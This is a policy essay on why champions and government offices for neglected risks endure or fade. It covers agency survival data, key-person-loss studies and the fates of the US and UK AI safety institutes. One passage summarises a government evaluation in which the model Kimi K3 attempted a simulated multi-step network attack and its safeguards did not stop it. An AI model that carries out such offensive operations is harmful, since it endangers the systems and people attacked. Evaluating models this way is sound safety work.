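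Lewis left advisory commissions and research institutions out of his sample. A new office for a neglected risk is often one or the other, so his figure may be too optimistic for such offices. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve survival studies, three of which tested advisory bodies separately. Two found that advisory bodies were more likely to end than other organizations, and the third found no effect.

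Lewis's data record 251 agency endings over 6,550 agency-years (one agency observed for one year), or about 3.8 percent a year. If that risk were constant, which it isn't, a new agency would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting the 19 years that Proxmire needed. If policy windows again open about once every ten years, the agency would have a 72 percent chance of surviving until the first one opened, compared with 85 percent for an advocate who keeps going for 19 years.

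### Who closes them?

The calculation treats the end of an agency and the opening of a policy window as independent, which Lewis's results make doubtful. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House, and more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the other's. A change of administration can also open a policy window, so the same election can bring in people who want to act on an issue or people who want to close the office that works on it.

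Creating an office by law gives it some protection. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. New Deal bodies created by executive or departmental order had lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the rest, though the first group had only eight bodies. A separate budget line, which Lewis used as a rough measure of size, made no clear difference to whether an agency survived.

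Congress can cut or end a program while the agency that runs it survives. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003, and separated the programs that ended from those that Congress restructured. Both outcomes were common. Congress was most likely to end, cut or transform a program when its partisan makeup differed greatly from that of the Congress that had enacted it. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* reports that, in a dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, repeal of a statute also became more likely once voters had removed the coalition behind it.

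Political allies also close offices. A Democratic president and Congress ended 83 percent of the New Deal bodies that did not survive, and most of these had never operated under a Republican president or Congress. Many were emergency bodies, and some had presumably finished their work. An office for a continuing risk never fully finishes its work, but its supporters may still decide to merge it into another body. Carpenter and Lewis found, in a study that Kuipers and colleagues review, that federal agencies were less likely to be closed in years of budget deficit than in years of surplus, perhaps because closing an agency costs money in the short term.

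### Abolition, hollowing out and mission drift

The twelve studies in that review found that between 37 and 75 percent of organizations ended. The range is partly due to differences in country and period, but much of it is due to definitions. Some researchers count a change of name as an ending because they see it as a sign of politicians exercising control. Others count an organization as surviving until someone disbands it.

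Neither definition quite fits a keeper. In 1995 Congress ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. That counts as a death in Lewis's data, though much of the expertise survived. An office with no staff and no director would still count as alive. This section therefore separates three ways an office can fail.

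When a government abolishes an office, the closure is at least public. Newspapers report it, staff look for other posts in the field, and supporters know that they need a replacement. The US Bureau of Mines lost its funding in 1995, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. One of its original duties was to improve miners' safety, but a separate agency had been doing that work for two decades by the time the bureau closed, so the work did not depend on the bureau's survival.

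Hollowing out takes away an office's staff, leadership, money or publications while the office still exists on paper. A government that can't repeal the law behind an office, or wants to avoid an argument over repeal, can leave posts vacant. Congress did something close to this in 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. It never repealed the act that created the office. Hollowing out can be worse for an issue than abolition, since people outside may assume that somebody is still doing the work. It is fairly easy to detect from the number of staff, the date of the last report and whether the office has a permanent head.

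Mission drift is harder to see because the office may still be busy and well funded. The Australian Wheat Board began as a collective body for farmers and became an international trader so determined to sell wheat that it was caught up in the scandal over the UN's Oil-for-Food program in Iraq, which ended it. Kuipers and colleagues cite it as a single institution changing over time, and it kept its staff and money as it changed. An office created to study one danger can drift the same way, toward whatever its current ministers will pay for. How far the UK and US AI institutes have done so is a separate question. Lewis notes that he would have counted more endings if he had included agencies whose missions changed so much that they were in effect different agencies.

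### The Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee is an advisory body, the kind that tends to end sooner, but Parliament created it by statute, in the Climate Change Act 2008. The act sets a target for emissions in 2050 and requires the government to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, about 12 years ahead. The committee recommends a level for each budget, and ministers who choose a different level must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must respond by mid-October.

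The statute may have helped protect the Climate Change Committee as early as 2010, when a new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats reviewed hundreds of public bodies and closed many of them. The coalition kept the committee but withdrew its funding from the Sustainable Development Commission and abolished the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which had existed since 1970. Neither of those two had been set up by an act of Parliament. The coalition might well have kept the committee anyway, since David Cameron had called for a climate law while in opposition and only a handful of MPs had voted against it.

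Labour, coalition and Conservative governments then put six carbon budgets into law, in line with the committee's advice. In 2019 Theresa May's government also followed the committee's recommendation to tighten the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut to net zero. Britain met the first three budgets, partly because the recession after 2008 reduced emissions. However, the committee cannot compel ministers to act. When Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, in September 2023, it could do little more than publish an unfavorable assessment.

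The committee also kept working through a long gap in its leadership. Its chair, Lord Deben, left in the summer of 2023, and a permanent successor took over about two years later. The chief executive left in 2024. The committee still published its annual reports under an interim chair, and in February 2025 it advised on the seventh carbon budget, recommending that emissions fall 87 percent from 1990 levels by 2040. An issue that depended on one advocate would probably have stalled for most of those two years.

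The committee may face a harder test after the next general election, which has to take place by August 2029. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won, and Reform UK, the party to the right of the Conservatives, also wants to abandon net zero. The committee has never faced a government that opposed its purpose outright, so its 18 years of survival are weaker evidence of its durability than they seem. In Lewis's American data, a statute roughly halved an agency's risk of ending, but repeal in Washington usually needs the House, the Senate and the president. A British government with a solid majority in the Commons can repeal an act far more easily.

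### The White House pandemic offices

The White House has set up two pandemic offices in a decade and lost both. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration created a directorate for global health security and biodefense on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president. No statute required it. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, dissolved the directorate in a reorganization. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the administration, and other staff moved to directorates with wider duties, mainly one that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

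Beth Cameron, the directorate's first leader, argued in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that closing it had contributed to the slow American response to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate after the reorganization, replied in the same newspaper that the experts and their work had survived. Both could be partly right, because staff can keep their knowledge after a merger but lose a superior whose only job is pandemics and who can take a warning directly to top officials.

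President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. Congress tried to make the arrangement more permanent in December 2022, when it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the Executive Office of the President in a large spending law. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general. In an interview with *Time* in April 2024, Trump said he would get rid of the office.

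The president did not need Congress to repeal the statute to weaken the office. Friedrichs left when the administration changed in January 2025, and by the middle of that year the office reportedly had almost no staff. Gerald Parker, who had taken charge of biosecurity and pandemic response at the White House, resigned in July after about six months. The statute seems to have kept the office from being abolished, as the first pandemic office was, but not from losing nearly all its staff.

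The British committee also has a statute, so the law alone can't explain the difference. Its members serve fixed terms and report to Parliament, and campaigners could go to court if ministers ignored their duties under the act. The American office existed to advise a president who did not want its advice, and Congress can't make a president fill its posts. Stark's finding about central agencies also applies here, because few White House staff stay on when the presidency changes parties. An office there would have lost much of its institutional memory in 2025 even under a friendly successor. A later president could hire new staff without a new law, which is better than having no office, but they would have to rebuild most of the contacts and working knowledge.

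## How much is lost when a key person leaves?

No study seems to have measured what a policy issue loses when its main advocate leaves. Researchers have measured similar losses in lobbying, medical research, startups and software, where they can count revenue, papers or changes to code before and after someone leaves.

People often leave when the work is already going badly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. If an advocate gives up on an issue that the public has forgotten, the later decline may have little to do with the departure. The better studies therefore look for departures with an outside cause, such as a sudden death, or compare the people left behind with similar people who lost nobody.

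### When a contact leaves office

Former Senate staff who become lobbyists know how Congress works, and they also know the senator who used to employ them. Many lobbyists insist that clients pay for their knowledge of Congress. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist keeps that knowledge but loses access to the senator, so the change in the lobbyist's revenue gives an estimate of what the access was worth.

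Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that a lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent when the senator they had worked for left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger for senior senators. In *The Power of K Street*, the same economists put the loss at $177,000 a year for the typical lobbyist's practice. They saw a sharp break when the senator left, which makes it unlikely that both careers were just declining at the same time. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier version of the study, which found that lobbyists' revenue fell sharply even when the exit was unexpected, though few senators left that way.

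Of the five things a keeper has to maintain, this study is most relevant to working relationships. It probably also captures some trust, since a senator has more reason to believe a former employee than a stranger. The lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue, so a well-informed advocate who loses one powerful friend still has much to offer. But these lobbyists lost only one contact and were still working. An advocate who leaves takes every contact at once, so the loss to the issue is probably larger than 24 percent. Losing a contact can also lead a keeper to quit, because Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that former staff were more likely to stop lobbying once their old employer had left Congress.

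Revenue is an imperfect measure of influence because clients may pay for access that changes nothing. An advocate for a neglected risk may also have some influence without having any clients.

A departure can also give an organization a contact in government. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) identified 815 lobbyists who left 412 American lobbying firms for government jobs between 2001 and 2020. A firm's revenue rose by 36 percent, or roughly $320,000 a year, when one of its lobbyists made this move. The gain was about 40 percent if the lobbyist went to Congress and 20 percent if the lobbyist went to a federal agency. More than a third later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of those returned to their old firm. An advocacy group that loses its best person to a Senate office may therefore gain more than it loses, if somebody else can do the daily work. But the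 new official works for a different employer and can't simply keep promoting the group's proposals.

Egerod and McCrain also warn that common statistical methods can give biased results, or even the wrong sign, when firms gain and lose contacts at different times. This might affect older estimates in the field. The abrupt drop when a senator leaves is harder to attribute to such bias.

### When a leading scientist dies

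In *Superstar Extinction* (2008; final version 2010), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang examined what happened to medical researchers after an eminent coauthor died. Of 10,349 leading American life scientists, they identified 112 who had died suddenly, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. These scientists had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of US medical schools. The economists matched 96 percent of these coauthors with researchers who had similar careers but whose own eminent coauthors were still alive.

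After the scientists died, their coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals they published in, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Each scientist had 47 such coauthors on average, so each death reduced output by about as much as if two to four coauthors had stopped working, not counting the loss of the scientist's own papers.

The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear. The economists suggest that a scientist's last ideas take time to use up, and that coauthors may not feel the absence until they next apply for a grant. If policy work is similar, a group that loses its main expert could look healthy for several years while it runs out of things to propose.

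Azoulay and colleagues then tried to find out what the coauthors had lost. Coauthors lost most when they worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, or when the dead scientist's work was heavily cited. The deaths of scientists with ties to the government's grant panels did not do the most damage, although they should have if eminent scientists mainly help their collaborators get money. Former trainees did not lose more than other coauthors either. This suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas, and it is relevant to technical knowledge, especially knowledge that nobody has written down.

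The 5 to 8 percent figure is probably too low for a small advocacy group. The coauthors were faculty members, many with their own laboratories and grants, and on average about nine years had passed since they last published with the eminent scientist. Staff who depend on a director for their salaries and introductions have much less support from elsewhere.

### When the whole organization depends on one person

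Startups are closer to that situation. Becker and Hvide, in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, used the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs to measure how much their companies had depended on them. At larger startups, sales fell by about 60 percent on average, and many small ones did not survive. The damage seems to have come more from losing that particular person than from the disruption of changing leaders, so a smooth handover would probably have prevented only part of it.

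NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* covers 25,000 American startups in which a founder or early employee died. The deaths did large and persistent damage to survival, growth and productivity. The researchers' explanation is that a startup's first few members hold most of its expertise, customer relationships and sense of direction. Much the same could be said of a young advocacy group, with donors and officials in place of customers. These results may overstate the loss from an ordinary resignation, because most people who change jobs can still answer questions afterward.

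Open-source software offers a test of what happens to written work when its authors leave, because the code is public and in principle anyone can take it over. Programmers call the smallest number of developers whose loss would put a project in serious trouble its truck factor. A truck factor of one means key-person dependence. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated the truck factor of 1,932 popular projects by finding the smallest group of developers who were main authors of at least half of the files. In 57 percent of the projects, that group was one person. Until 2014 a single developer maintained OpenSSL, encryption software that two-thirds of all web servers relied on. That year a serious bug called Heartbleed was discovered, which affected millions of sites.

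In 315 of the projects, every core developer had left at some point. New core developers took over 128 of these, or 41 percent. Usually one person was enough, and 64 percent of the takeovers happened within the first year.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller. About 90 percent had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those attracted a new one. The results differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if the project's most recent change came at least a year after that developer's last one. A project with no further changes after its developers left would therefore not count as abandoned, so their 41 percent figure may be too high. Younger projects recovered more often in the sample of popular projects, but older ones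 did in the larger sample.

Anyone may use a draft bill, as with open-source code, but the software studies suggest that publishing one is not enough to keep it alive. Avelino and colleagues heard from 33 developers who had rescued projects, and just over half of those who gave a reason had stepped in because they were using the software themselves. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code. An advocate's successor may have similar trouble taking over a donor list or committee seat that is in the predecessor's name.

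Someone whose product breaks because of unmaintained code has a reason to fix the code that week. Few people have such an immediate reason to work on a risk that has not yet caused harm, because an unmaintained plan for a future disaster causes no trouble until the disaster happens. Recovery rates for neglected policy issues could easily be lower than for software.

### Who comes in afterward

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found another effect of a leading scientist's death, one that the study of coauthors could not detect. It covered everyone working in the field, including people who had never collaborated with the scientist. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 scientists had worked before they died, about half of them after a long illness, with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

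After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers before the death, so the increase from others made up for the decline within five years. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They addressed the subfield's main questions but drew on newer work from outside it, and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's research.

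The new authors were mostly outsiders, and few had been the dead scientist's rivals in the subfield. It seems more likely that outsiders had not wanted to challenge such a prominent figure than that the scientist had kept them out. Of the 452 eminent scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied, only three had sat on grant panels in the five years before their deaths, and another three had edited journals. The growth came mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. It was weaker where the survivors formed a tight group or controlled funding, although many of those differences were too uncertain to rely on.

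*Don't follow the leader* (2023), a study of leading academics in general, found a related pattern among living leaders. They produced novel ideas at a higher rate than other academics. But the groups of researchers who took most inspiration from them added little novelty of their own, even though these groups received more citations.

A dominant advocate could have the same effect without intending it. Officials and journalists get used to calling one person, and someone with a different proposal may decide that the issue already has its advocate. When that advocate leaves, newcomers may well improve the stock of proposals and may find new ways to interest the public. But they will have far fewer relationships and much less institutional memory. If they resemble the scientists who entered after a death, they will not build much on their predecessor's work, and could repeat a mistake the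 predecessor would have warned them about.

I doubt that a neglected risk would attract newcomers as readily as medical research does. US medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, and scientists can apply for public grants to move into a new subfield. A small policy field may have only a few dozen qualified people and no money to bring in more. Even in medicine, the newcomers did not produce more in total, because they wrote correspondingly less in other subfields. Five years is also a long time to wait if a policy window opens in the second year.

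Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a dominant figure may be useful when a field is young and people need shared assumptions to build on. This seems to apply to advocacy too, since an issue with only one serious advocate probably needs that person more than it needs variety.

### A worked example

None of these studies gives the chance that a keeper will still be there when a policy window opens, but a simple calculation can show what that chance depends on. If a keeper has the same probability h of leaving or closing each year, the chance that the keeper remains after T years is (1 − h)^T. In an invented example where the window opens in eight years, the chance is (1 − h)^8.

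| Keeper | Calculation | Chance of a working keeper after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| One champion, with a 15 percent chance of leaving each year | 0.85^8 | 27 percent |
| At least one of three such champions, if they leave independently | 1 − (1 − 0.27)^3 | 61 percent |
| The same three, with a 30 percent chance that one event removes them all | 0.61 × 0.7 | 43 percent |
| One office, with a 5 percent chance of closing each year | 0.95^8 | 66 percent |
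| The same office, if half of surviving offices have stopped working on the issue | 0.66 × 0.5 | 33 percent |

A champion with a 15 percent chance of leaving each year stays for six or seven years on average. The 5 percent annual risk for an office is slightly higher than the 3.8 percent in Lewis's data on American agencies.

Judged on survival alone, an office is far better than a single champion, but it loses most of that advantage if half of the surviving offices have stopped working on the issue because they lost capacity or their mission drifted. Three champions do almost as well as a fully working office, but only if they leave for reasons unrelated to one another.

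Recruiting more champions helps less than it seems to when they share a risk. With three champions, the chance that at least one remains is 43 percent. A fourth raises it to 50 percent, but no number of champions can raise it above 70 percent, because there is a 30 percent chance that they all leave together. Removing the shared risk would raise the chance for the original three to 61 percent.

If one champion and one office from the last row of the table fail independently, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one of them is still working on the issue. That is higher than the chance for either alone, or for three champions who share a risk. In this example, whether a keeper is a person or an office matters less than whether it still does the work and whether it would fail at the same time as the others.

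The calculation ignores replacements. If someone replaced a departing lone champion 41 percent of the time, as happened in the popular software projects, the chance of having a champion would rise from 27 to 57 percent. With the 27 percent recovery rate that Nourry and colleagues found, the chance would be 47 percent. Both figures are on the high side, since the replacement could also leave.

A constant yearly risk is as unrealistic for people as for agencies, since someone who has campaigned for 15 years is probably less likely to quit than a beginner.

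### Losing everyone at once

The 30 percent in the example stands for any shared cause of loss, and researchers have studied such causes much less than individual departures. A possible example is the Point Cloud Library, one of the software projects that Avelino and colleagues examined, which had more than 2,000 files. It had six core developers, and fewer than 6 percent of the projects had more than five, so by that measure it was among the safest. All six had joined in 2011. Five of them made their last changes before May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015. A nonprofit had supported the project financially, and its website and social media accounts also went quiet in 2014.

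The timing suggests a common cause, though Avelino and colleagues do not establish one. Funding may have run out, or people who started together may have left together. At least two developers in their survey argued that a project backed by a company has little need to worry about its truck factor, but that is true only while the company keeps supporting the project.

Advocates who would all lose their positions for the same reason should count as closer to one keeper than to several. In government, the obvious shared cause is a change of administration, like the one that nearly emptied the White House pandemic office in 2025. Outside government, several advocates may depend on one foundation or work at the same AI company.

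Shared losses can also come just when the champions are needed. Suppose that in the example, the same election removes the three champions and opens the window. If all three worked for the outgoing government, the chance that one of them is still in place is close to zero, whatever the average over eight years. A legislator who kept their seat, or a university researcher with a permanent post, would still be available.

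## What happened to government work on AI risk when its champions left?

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for AI safety in November 2023, around the time of the summit that Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. Both founding leaders left office within 15 months. Sunak's Conservatives lost the general election of July 2024, and Joe Biden handed over to Donald Trump in January 2025. The two cases are unusually well matched for comparison because both institutes tested advanced AI models, neither was established by statute, and each passed to a government of the opposing party.

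UK AISI now has several times the budget of the US AI institute and is about to get more. The US institute has no permanent head and had little influence on the main American decisions about AI models in 2026.

### The US AI institute under two presidents

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became its first director in February 2024. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's first budget at $10 million. Its staff tested models by agreement with the companies that made them, but could not demand a model or require anyone to act on the results.

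Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Kelly left about two weeks later and afterward joined the AI company Anthropic. The institute outlasted both the order and its director. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to SSTI, a nonprofit that covers technology policy, the institute's new role was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research.

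In the first 15 months of Trump's second term, the institute lost its founder and its director and was renamed, but it kept much of its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming more than cosmetic. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the administration wanted the institute to help industry. But its tasks still included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and later in 2025 its staff published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

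### Three heads in thirteen weeks

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the institute. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to *Washington Post* reporting quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department gave no reason, so its account doesn't contradict the Anthropic explanation, but the evidence for that explanation is anonymous.

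Burns seems to have lost the job because of the same background that made him unusually well qualified for it. If that explanation is right, any government that wants an expert in charge has a problem. Few people have worked directly on the most advanced models, and most of those who have did so at a handful of companies, so a quarrel with one company can rule out many of the qualified candidates.

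The department instead appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, as *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as director only two weeks earlier, and he still held both jobs in November.

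### Absent from the decision

The institute's leadership was changing during the most forceful American intervention in AI so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models, and lifted the controls after about two weeks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The institute seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but neither appears to have affected the decision much.

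The institute may have mattered more at the end of the episode. Anthropic said that the institute's researchers had tested the company's new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", and that verdict presumably made it easier to lift the controls. Still, this was a policy window on the subject the institute existed to study, and nobody with the power to decide had to listen to its staff, even though they were competent and worked for the department that issued the order.

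By then other agencies were taking over some of their work. In an executive order signed on June 2, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the newspaper's account that some officials thought a new group was getting work the institute already did.

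### Did the institute stop publishing?

NIST (2026) released the institute's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, less than six weeks after news of the pause. It also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance on evaluating how much AI helps people do harmful things. An Associated Press report of November 8, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is therefore too sweeping when it states that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". Either the pause ended fairly quickly or it never covered Chinese models. The public can learn much less from these reports about what the leading American models can do.

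The best evidence that the technical work continued is a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was released on July 16, Fall's resignation became public on July 20, and the institutes published their results on July 23. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying offensive operations.

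A team can evidently do good work for a while without a director, particularly when it has a partner abroad. But it may be able to report on fewer subjects. Khanna (2026), writing as the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the institute's latest evaluations left out Chinese models' censorship and propaganda. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the institute was supposed to study these and publish the results as appropriate.

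The institute shows some of the usual signs of hollowing out, but not all. It has no permanent head, some staff have left, and its reports cover less, but it still publishes. Its regular budget is $10 million, the same as in 2024. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because the institute is also spending half of a $10 million government loan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the government's capacity insufficient for extreme AI risks and proposes a much larger version of the institute with its own secure computing facilities.

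### A line to the White House

In the autumn of 2026 the institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The administration had decided to call AI "super intelligence", which *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) presents as an attempt to improve the technology's image. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes the institute as industry's main contact in government, so its work seems to have changed less than its name.

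A less public change could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could give it more prominence, and perhaps more money.

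The institute's informal link to a White House office would probably give it more influence while the current White House wants its advice, but make its findings easier to suppress when that advice is unwanted. The institute's main problem in June was that senior officials could ignore it, and optimists reasonably argue that a White House office with a stake in its work might make sure they heard its findings. UK AISI had a similar link while its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. However, both White House pandemic offices lost their standing when the president or his advisers lost interest. An informal arrangement is weaker still, because an official can end it without telling anyone outside.

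### UK AISI after Sunak

Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute that Sunak had founded. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

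This remit was narrower, but it still covered the extreme risks that had led Sunak to create the institute. In July 2025, UK AISI announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The institute's continued support for alignment research suggests that its mission has not drifted to the point where "security" means only protection from hackers and criminals.

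UK AISI's work also reached the companies. Transformer found that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that its American counterpart had discovered. The comparison could be a little unfair, because the Americans may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish. But outsiders can check only published findings, and by that measure UK AISI was well ahead.

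UK AISI depended heavily on Jade Leung, who helped to establish it and was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. This gave the institute a direct route to the head of government, but it also meant that one person's departure would leave two important posts empty. In September 2026, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister, Leung gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which promised a new adviser "in due course".

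Leung remained involved, becoming vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. A vice-chair can still explain old decisions to new staff and introduce a successor to the right people. Leung may not have time to do this, but neither Kelly nor Burns got a comparable role at the American institute.

UK AISI has also changed directors. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser when Sunak founded the institute. A Labour government regained some institutional memory by letting somebody from the founding Conservative team return to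 help run it.

A month after Leung's announcement, the institute got more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirms "an additional £120 million investment" (about $161 million) in UK AISI for testing, research and technical standards. The Associated Press puts the American institute's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, and Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the American funding with the loan included. These comparisons imply an annual UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, so the new money equals nearly two years' funding, although the government may spread it over a longer period.

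Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the pledge to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Similar incidents alarmed Washington. Trump responded in September by asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. British ministers who wanted to act already had a working institute they could fund. The American institute had less to offer then, with an acting head who also ran its parent agency.

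UK AISI can't force a company to submit a model or delay a release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as following a delicate path while calls for regulation get louder. The institute needs companies to keep giving it access, which makes it awkward for its staff to campaign for laws those companies oppose. The Treasury's package may add to this problem because it includes a separate laboratory for AI and biosecurity that will get up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

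### Why did the two institutes fare so differently?

Six explanations seem plausible, and the two institutes differ clearly on four of them.

| Possible explanation | US AI institute | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, with £120 million more promised |
| Technical staff | Small, well-regarded team; some departures | More than three times as many people |
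| Legal basis | No statute | No statute |
| Handover of leaders | One removed within days, the next gone in three months | Leung stayed as vice-chair; Sunak's former adviser returned as a director |
| Support across parties | Republicans and Democrats in Congress | Founded by Conservatives, kept and funded by Labour |
| New government's aims | Light regulation and faster innovation | AI security as part of national security |

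Neither institute has a legal basis, so that can't explain the difference, but it could affect what happens next. In late June 2026 a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the American institute's existing duties into law and raise its authorized funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted to authorize much more, but a House rule prevented it. A statute would not have made the president's advisers consult the institute in June, but it might have made them think harder before giving similar work to other agencies.

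Support across parties doesn't distinguish the two either, at least among legislators. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, includes the Republican senator's letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, partly because it had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Khanna, a Democrat, demanded to know why CAISI kept losing its leaders. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would authorize $100 million for it. Even OpenAI asked for a stronger institute. But none of these supporters could choose its director or order the White House to listen to it. A British prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, so support in the governing party helps an office like UK AISI much more.

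The other four explanations are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A government that values an institute gives it money, the money pays for staff, and ministers take more care over who will run it next. On this reading, the new government's aims explain nearly everything else. But an institute's funding and staff could also affect how much a new government values it. Sunak's government put £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI, which could then hire people whose findings made it worth keeping. The US institute, with $10 million, had less to show a new president.

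The order of events in the United States helps a little in explaining what happened to the institute. Its regular budget was $10 million under Biden, so Trump's aims can't explain why it started so small. Its work also continued largely intact after the change of party, and its worst troubles came more than a year later. Lewis's data on American agencies suggest a higher risk under a president from a different party, but a general dislike of Biden's creations doesn't explain the timing of the damage.

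Two developments fit the timing better. The administration quarreled with Anthropic, which is apparently why the institute lost Burns, and officials became alarmed about what new models could do in cyberattacks. That alarm made model testing far more important to the White House, and officials who had taken little interest in it began to compete for control of it. An office can lose influence because its issue has become too important to leave to a small office, so the people who kept a risk issue alive may not be the ones who deal with it once it gets attention.

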